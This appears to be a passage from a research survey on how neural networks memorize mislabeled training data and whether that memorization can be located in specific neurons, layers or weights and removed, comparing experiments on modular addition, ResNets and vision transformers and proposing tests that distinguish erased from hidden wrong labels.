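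Removing neurons from both ends addresses the main objection to the ResNet-9 result, which is that wrong answers may simply be more fragile. If they were, they should have been lost first in both cases. In Doshi and colleagues' network, the answers affected depended on which neurons were removed, which is good evidence that the two groups of neurons had different functions.

The division is between groups of neurons, though, and doesn't link a particular wrong answer to a few specific neurons. The low-scoring neurons also canceled small errors in the rule-following part of the network, which affected the loss but hardly changed the accuracy. As in *Reason to Rote*, the network still computed the correct answer for corrupted pairs, but memorization outweighed it. The output scores had two peaks, one at the correct answer and a higher one at the corrupted answer.

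### Separable by frequency but not by neuron

Liu and Lu, whose networks also learned addition with remainders, replaced up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. They used two methods to separate the rule from the exceptions.

One method selects whole neurons. They ranked neurons by the same periodicity score (computed from the output weights alone), or by a measure they call strength, which doesn't assume that the solution is periodic:

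strength = max|w| · φ(max|u| + max|v|),

where u and v are the neuron's weights for the two input numbers, w its weights for the answers and φ its activation function. The top of the ranking gave them a group that generalized best, and the bottom gave them the smallest group that still reproduced the wrong answers to a chosen accuracy. In wide enough networks, the two groups had no neurons in common.

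The other method, frequency filtering, keeps every neuron but reduces its weights to one frequency, the strongest in w. This recovered almost perfect accuracy on unseen pairs even at 80% noise. A network built from only the discarded frequencies still reproduced many of the wrong answers and generalized poorly.

Selecting neurons improved accuracy on unseen pairs much less than filtering did. Even when Liu and Lu selected the best neurons and then filtered those, accuracy was well below what they got by filtering the whole network, so the neurons they left out must have contained a useful part of the rule. Finding two groups that don't overlap shows only that each is sufficient for its purpose, not that one contains only the rule and the other only exceptions.

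This also qualifies the result of Doshi and colleagues. Their network was already correct on nearly all the unseen pairs, so removing neurons could hardly improve it. The low-scoring neurons might have contained weak traces of the rule, but the network didn't need them. At heavier noise, where the full network does badly on unseen pairs, such traces start to affect its accuracy.

Filtering worked less cleanly in a transformer. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the weights that produce its answers.

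| | Clean training pairs | Mislabeled training pairs (wrong answer given) | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

More than a third of the wrong answers remained, so some of the memorization either used the same frequencies as the rule or took place elsewhere in the network. Filtering also doesn't divide the two-layer networks exactly, because the outputs of the two filtered parts don't add up to the original output.

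### Separate or shared neurons

| | Doshi and colleagues | Liu and Lu | *Reason to Rote* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two-layer network | Mainly two-layer networks | Small transformers |
| Share of wrong answers | 35% in the pruning experiment | Up to 80% | Mainly 5% |
| How neurons divide | Two groups with largely different roles | Two groups, but with the rule spread over both | The same neurons serve the rule and its exceptions |

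The order of learning may explain part of this difference. Liu and Lu's networks fitted their training answers quickly but learned to answer unseen pairs only much later, a delay known as grokking. A network that memorizes before it has learned the rule has no rule-following neurons to adjust, so it has to fit the exceptions some other way. The addition model in *Reason to Rote* learned the rule first and could fit each exception by adjusting neurons that already followed it. Image classifiers usually learn the true classes first, so if this explanation is right, they should memorize wrong labels mostly with neurons they also use for ordinary recognition. This explanation is a guess. One could test it by training the modular-addition network on correct answers until it generalizes, then adding the wrong answers and checking whether the two clusters of neurons still form.

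Spare neurons probably matter too. Liu and Lu's two groups became distinct only in wide networks. Doshi and colleagues varied the width from 500 to 10,000 neurons and found that the number needed for the rule grew more slowly than the width, so wider networks had a larger share free for other uses. But when they regularized the network by penalizing large weights strongly enough, the low-scoring cluster almost disappeared, and the network gave the correct answers even for corrupted pairs.

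The answer also depends on what one counts as a unit. In Liu and Lu's networks, the rule and the exceptions overlapped within neurons but could be separated by frequency. The researchers knew to look at frequencies only because the task has a known solution, and nobody has a comparable solution for telling frogs from trucks. If a ResNet's neurons both recognize images and carry memorized labels, some other description of its activations might still separate the two functions, but the greedy search could not find that description because it can only switch off whole neurons.

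## Removing memorized wrong labels

If a small, known part of a network stored its wrong labels, one could repair the network by changing that part and leaving the rest alone. The argument for this kind of local removal has three premises:

1. One can identify a part of the network on which the wrong labels depend.
2. The network doesn't need that part for clean examples.
3. Changing the part erases the wrong labels, rather than just keeping them from reaching the output.

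Whole layers are unpromising targets for removal. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* reported that fully reversing memorization in OPT took 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. In ResNets, the layers needed for mislabeled images were largely the ones needed for clean images. Neurons look more promising, since removing about five of them from ResNet-9 flips the answer for an average mislabeled image, but that may only mean that such answers are fragile. Methods for training on noisy labels also provide evidence, because several of them treat one part of the network differently from the rest.

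### Stopping the late layers early

Early stopping ends training when accuracy on validation images no longer improves, before the network has fitted most of the wrong labels. Bai, Yang and colleagues argued in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) that a single stopping point for the whole network is a poor compromise, because label noise harms the late layers sooner and more severely than the early ones.

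To test this, they trained ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for different numbers of epochs. Each time, they froze the network up to a chosen layer, reset the layers after it, trained those on clean labels and measured test accuracy. For the final layer, they used the unmodified network's accuracy. The later the chosen layer, the fewer epochs of training on noisy labels it took for accuracy to peak, and the further accuracy fell afterward.

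The comparison favors the early layers, though. Freezing the network up to layer 9 leaves half of it to retrain on clean labels, which can repair a lot of damage, while freezing it up to layer 17 leaves only the final layer. Accuracy would probably fall more for the later layers even if noise harmed all layers equally.

Bai and colleagues' method, progressive early stopping, gives the late layers less training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it has three steps:

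1. Train the whole network on the noisy labels for 25 epochs.
2. Freeze everything before the last of the four stages, reset the rest and train it on the noisy labels for 7 epochs.
3. Freeze the last stage too, reset the final layer and train it on the noisy labels for 5 epochs.

They compared the result with the same network after step 1. Besides test accuracy, they reported how well the network's predictions pick out correctly labeled training images. Recall, r, is the share of correct labels that the network predicts. Precision, q, is the share of correct labels among all the given labels that match its predictions. If c is the share of training labels that are correct, these figures also reveal how many wrong labels the network outputs:

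share of wrong labels output = c · r · (1/q − 1) / (1 − c).

The last two columns of the table use this formula.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy after step 1 | Test accuracy after step 3 | Wrong labels output after step 1 | Wrong labels output after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 82.6% | 85.9% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| 50% random | 70.8% | 75.9% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 45% pair-flip | 60.6% | 62.4% | 31% | 32% |
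| 40% dependent on the image | 74.7% | 77.1% | 13% | 13% |

At 50% random noise, the network after step 1 misclassified about 29% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the network would give an unseen image any particular wrong label about 3% of the time. It gave 4.2% of the mislabeled training images the wrong label it had been trained on, so it had memorized very few of those labels. Progressive early stopping raised test accuracy by five points even though there were almost no memorized labels to remove.

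The gain may come from the training algorithm and learning rate used in the later steps. Step 1 used large updates (a learning rate of 0.1), while steps 2 and 3 used a different algorithm, Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Smaller updates at the end of training often improve accuracy by themselves. Training all the layers for another 12 epochs with Adam at the same low learning rate would show how much the resetting and freezing contribute.

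The full method then trains the network on the images whose labels match the network's predictions. With 45% pair-flip noise, this raised test accuracy to 88.4%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training. Steps 2 and 3 added less than two points in the earlier comparison, so most of the improvement probably came from selecting which images to train on.

*Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) trains for longer instead of stopping early, and gradually removes the examples most likely to be mislabeled. Yuan, Feng and Liu argue that the usual method of selecting examples with a small loss misses clean examples that are hard to learn. *Late Stopping* changes the dataset, so it doesn't depend on knowing where the network memorizes wrong labels.

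### Dividing the weights

One can also choose individual weights instead of layers. In *Robust Early-Learning*, Xia and colleagues (2021) separate a network's critical weights, which are important for fitting clean labels, from the rest at every training step. They report that the other weights tend to fit noisy labels and generalize poorly. The idea comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis that only some of a network's weights matter for generalization. According to Wei and colleagues, the critical weights receive normal gradient updates, while the others only shrink toward zero.

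In Bai and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with 50% random label noise, the method of Xia and colleagues reached a test accuracy of 82.6%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary training and 87.5% for the full version of progressive early stopping. Treating the weights differently therefore helps, but the improvement doesn't establish that the weights being shrunk would otherwise have memorized the wrong labels, because shrinking weights limits memorization even without selecting among them. Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels and found that ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, could bring its accuracy on those labels close to zero. A useful control for Xia and colleagues' method would be to shrink the same number of randomly chosen weights.

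The method also divides the weights again at every step, so a weight can be critical at one step and not at the next. It therefore doesn't produce a fixed set of weights that one could delete from a finished network.

*Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* (2024) splits each weight into a sum, w = σ + γ, instead of sorting the weights into groups. Early in training, the method encourages updates to σ, which should learn the clean labels. Later it shifts the updates to γ, which should absorb the wrong ones. The final network uses only σ. This lets a single weight both learn clean labels and memorize wrong ones, which seems realistic given how much clean and mislabeled examples share. But the schedule only separates what the network learns early from what it learns late, and hard clean examples are also learned late, so γ may absorb some of those too.

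### Assigning memorization to chosen neurons

Maini and colleagues developed a training method that decides in advance which neurons will memorize. Their example-tied dropout works as follows:

1. In each layer, choose a fraction p_gen of the neurons to be active for every example. These are the generalization neurons.
2. Give each training example its own small subset of the remaining neurons, with a size set by p_mem. These memorization neurons are active only when the network trains on an example they belong to.
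3. After training, set all the memorization neurons to zero.

To fit a frog mislabeled "truck", the network can use the generalization neurons and the frog's own memorization neurons. All the other frogs push the generalization neurons toward "frog", but only some share any of this frog's memorization neurons, so it should be easier to produce "truck" through the memorization neurons. Once they do, the error p − y is close to zero, and the mislabeled image has little further effect on the generalization neurons. This account is an inference from how gradients cancel, and Maini and colleagues didn't test it separately.

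They trained ResNet-9 this way with 10% label noise. The table gives its accuracy before and after they dropped the memorization neurons. Accuracy on mislabeled images is how often the network outputs the wrong label it was trained on.

| Dataset | Mislabeled images | Clean training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
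| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The remaining 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to the rate expected without memorization. The network misclassified 17.3% of test images, so if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong labels, it would give an unseen image one particular wrong label 1.9% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.08% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN. Dropping the neurons removed nearly all the wrong labels from the network's output.

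The method also made the network start misclassifying about 9% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, or some 4,100 of 45,000. Maini and colleagues found that most of these were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original dataset. The method therefore separated the wrong labels fairly well from typical images but not from atypical ones, which the network also has to learn individually.

This loss of accuracy depends on the fractions of neurons. Each cell below gives the accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 training images, followed by the accuracy on mislabeled ones, after the memorization neurons were dropped.

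| p_gen | p_mem = 0.1 | p_mem = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.2%, 2.9% | 86.9%, 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 89.9%, 3.1% | 91.7%, 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 93.0%, 4.9% | 95.0%, 6.9% |

With more generalization neurons, the network retains more of the clean images but also more of the wrong labels. The wrong labels still mostly disappear across the whole range, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a particular number of these neurons.

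Maini and colleagues also trained a network with ordinary dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and a sparse network with only 40% of its weights. Both fitted all the clean images and at least 99.5% of the wrong labels, so using only part of the network at a time is not enough to prevent memorization. The comparison is a little uneven, because the example-tied network had also fitted 99.3% of the wrong labels until its memorization neurons were dropped, and the other two networks had no such neurons to drop. Comparing test accuracy would be more useful, but the paper doesn't report it for an ordinary ResNet-9 trained on the same labels. The rise from 79.3% to 82.7% only compares the example-tied network before and after its memorization neurons were dropped.

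Example-tied dropout cannot locate memorization in a network that has already been trained, because the experimenter must assign the neurons before training starts. Applying it to an existing model therefore means retraining from scratch. The experiment shows that wrong labels can be confined to chosen neurons, but not that networks confine them without this assignment. The method's practical advantage is that it doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong.

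### Penalizing memorization in one layer

According to Maini and colleagues, Stephenson and colleagues proposed regularizing the final layer to reduce memorization. Becker and colleagues' experiments with random-label probes come close to testing this idea. Their penalty on the vision transformer's last layer rose steeply with that layer's probe's confidence in an image's random label, which pushed the network to discard details that distinguish individual images. Like example-tied dropout, the penalty doesn't require knowing which class labels are wrong.

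On ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, the penalty reduced the network's accuracy on the wrong labels and substantially improved test accuracy, while accuracy on the correct labels stayed high. Without added noise, the best setting raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%.

The penalty did not help on every dataset. A Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 still fitted its training labels after the penalty had made the random labels unreadable, and its test accuracy fell. In a version of ImageNet where some classes have very few images, the penalized transformer failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. As with example-tied dropout, suppressing memorization reduced accuracy on rare cases.

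When Becker and colleagues penalized only the last layer, image-specific information became easier to read in earlier layers, as described above for prediction depth. When they instead penalized only layer 8, the probe there could predict almost none of the random labels, but the probes on neighboring layers did only slightly worse than before. In this transformer, information can reach layer 9 only through layer 8's output, so that output must still have contained the details that distinguish the images, in a form that layer 8's probe couldn't use.

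Penalizing all 12 layers made the random labels hard to read at the end of every layer, but additional probes inside the last four layers could still predict some of them. Test accuracy didn't improve. In RoBERTa, a penalty on the last layer made the labels harder to read throughout the network. So a local penalty doesn't always move memorization to other layers, but one has to check them to find out.

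Becker and colleagues tested whether the vision transformer's last layer still contained information about the random labels that the earlier probe had missed. They froze a network trained with the penalty and trained a new probe to predict the same random labels from its final representation. The new probe predicted 14.65% of them, compared with about 70% in a network trained without the penalty. (The paper gives the penalty's strength here as 10⁻⁴, probably a misprint for the 10⁴ it uses elsewhere.) They concluded that the penalty had reduced memorization rather than concealing it from one probe.

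This is good evidence of a large reduction, but not of complete erasure. With 100,000 possible labels, random guessing would get 0.001% right. The new probe was also linear and read only the last layer, so it could have missed information stored nonlinearly or in earlier layers.

In another test, Becker and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the network's outputs alone whether an image had been in the training set. It was right 64.3% of the time without the penalty and 62.3% with it, where guessing would give 50%, so the outputs still revealed most of what they had about the training set. Identifying a training image is different from recovering its label, but the small change is a reason not to treat one probe's failure as a general measure of what the network has forgotten.

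### Rewriting the output layer

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, repaired finished networks by replacing only the weights of the output layer. Their earlier work had found that hidden layers often separate the true classes better than the network's answers suggest. The new weights are meant to make use of this without any further training. The weights for "frog", for example, are calculated as follows:

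1. Collect the last hidden layer's activation vectors for all training images labeled "frog", including the mislabeled ones.
2. Find the direction through the origin along which these vectors vary most.
3. Reverse the direction if the vectors point against it on average.
4. Use it as the output weights for "frog", with the bias set to zero.

The repaired network assigns each image to the class whose direction best matches the image's activation vector. The repair requires no clean labels. Even with 40% of CIFAR-10 labels redrawn at random, most images labeled "frog" are still frogs, so they should largely determine the direction for that class.

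Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this on perceptrons, convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized. In most cases, replacing the output weights late in training immediately raised test accuracy. ResNet-18 was the main exception, and its accuracy often fell at lower noise rates. None of the probes they tried had found better class information in its later layers than the network was already using, so new output weights had no better information to draw on.

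Accuracy on the noisy training labels usually fell to about the share of those labels that were correct, as it would if the repaired network gave nearly every training image its true class. Ketha and Ramaswamy did not report accuracy on the mislabeled images separately, but the drop and the higher test accuracy together suggest that the network no longer output most of the wrong labels.

Ketha and Ramaswamy's edit leaves every hidden layer unchanged, so restoring the old output weights would bring back all the wrong labels. Wrong labels can return even with new weights. When Maini and colleagues reset the final layer of ResNet-9 and trained it only on clean examples, the network again output almost all of its wrong labels. Both studies replaced only the final layer but had opposite outcomes. The results may not be directly comparable, because the networks differed and Ketha and Ramaswamy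 calculated their weights from all the training images, including the mislabeled ones. Still, the hidden layers can retain a wrong label, and whether the network outputs it can depend on the output weights.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also made the edit at epoch 40 and then continued ordinary training on the noisy labels for 60 epochs. In many networks, test accuracy declined again, though usually not as far as without the edit. Some decline is unsurprising because the networks were training on the wrong labels again. A perceptron on CIFAR-10 with 80% of its labels randomized ended up worse than it would have without the edit. Convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST mostly kept their gains at low and moderate noise. These results come from single runs.

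### Hiding and erasing

In the toy network, editing a layer that learned nothing about the mislabeled example can still correct the network's answer. In the version where memorization changes only layer 1, changing layer 2's weight on h2 from −20 to 0 corrects the answer without affecting the answers on clean examples. But h2 is still 0.1 for the mislabeled example and 0 for all the others, so everything the network learned about that example remains in layer 1, and restoring the weight in layer 2 brings the wrong label back.

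Research on editing facts in language models has found something similar. Some editing methods first trace a fact to particular layers and then change only those. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layers identified this way did not predict where an edit would succeed. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov conclude from this result that successful edits may not reliably show where a fact is stored. An edit can work by overriding a fact on its way to the output, which may be possible at many layers. Facts and wrong class labels are different kinds of memory, but the same reasoning applies.

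Removing memorized wrong labels can be difficult even when the mislabeled examples are known, for instance after someone has checked the dataset by hand. The most reliable solution is to train a new network without those examples, but this can take a lot of compute. Machine unlearning adjusts the trained network instead, aiming for a similar result. The localization experiments suggest a difficulty with each of the obvious ways to do this.

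- Training further on clean examples may leave the wrong labels in place. In the toy network, clean examples never change the weights that matter, and in ResNet-9 they even helped to bring the wrong labels back.
- Training on the corrected labels pushes the answer for the frog from "truck" back to "frog". This may undo the original override, or it may add a second one that outweighs it. The output is "frog" in both cases.
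- Raising the loss on the wrong labels, known as gradient ascent, changes the layers with the largest gradients most. But when Dankers and Titov knew which layers had memorized, these gradients often pointed to the wrong ones. Gradient ascent may therefore suppress a label by changing layers that never stored it.

Maini and colleagues warn only that unlearning specific layers may not make a network forget what it has memorized. Unlearning could still work by changing the whole network at once, which could disturb every part that contributes to a memorized wrong label.

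### Testing for removal

A sound test compares the repaired network with a reference network trained in the same way and from the same starting weights, but without the mislabeled examples. The repaired network should match the reference rather than reach zero on every measure, because even a network not trained on the frog will sometimes classify it as a truck, and a linear probe can learn arbitrary labels from a network that never stored them. Since training varies from run to run, several pairs of networks would be better than one.

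The basic measurements are the share of mislabeled images that the model assigns their wrong training label, the share it assigns their true class, its accuracy on clean training images, and its accuracy on test images. Reporting these separately would have settled several of the questions above. Accuracy on rare or unusual clean images should also be reported separately, because example-tied dropout and the random-label penalty harmed accuracy most on these images.

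These measurements concern only the output. Further tests are necessary to find out whether the wrong labels are still in the network.

| Test | Expected if the labels are erased | Expected if they are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Train new probes at every layer on some of the wrong labels and test them on the rest | No better than in the reference network | Better in at least one layer |
| Reset the edited part and train it on clean examples only | Few wrong labels return | Many wrong labels return |
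| Train the whole network on the same wrong labels again | It learns them as slowly as the reference network | It learns them faster |

The retraining test applies the method Maini and colleagues used to identify redundant layers to a repaired network. It would be especially informative for example-tied dropout, where one could replace the memorization neurons with new ones, train those on clean examples and count how many wrong labels come back. If few came back, the generalization neurons would probably contain little information about them. If many did, the 3.1% would reflect a missing connection rather than missing information.

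As with retraining a single layer, recovering the wrong labels is more informative than failing to recover them, because a failure could just mean that the test was too weak. The learning-speed test is also harder to interpret because an edit that damages the network could slow down all learning. Training both networks on a new set of random labels for the same images would show whether any speed advantage is specific to the old labels.

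Whether hiding the wrong labels is enough depends on the purpose of the repair. It may be enough if the network only has to classify new images, provided that test accuracy recovers and nobody changes the weights afterward. If someone fine-tunes the network later, the hidden labels could reappear even when the new data contain no errors. If the aim is to stop the network from revealing information about particular training images, correcting its answers may not help much, as the small change in Becker and colleagues' membership test suggests.
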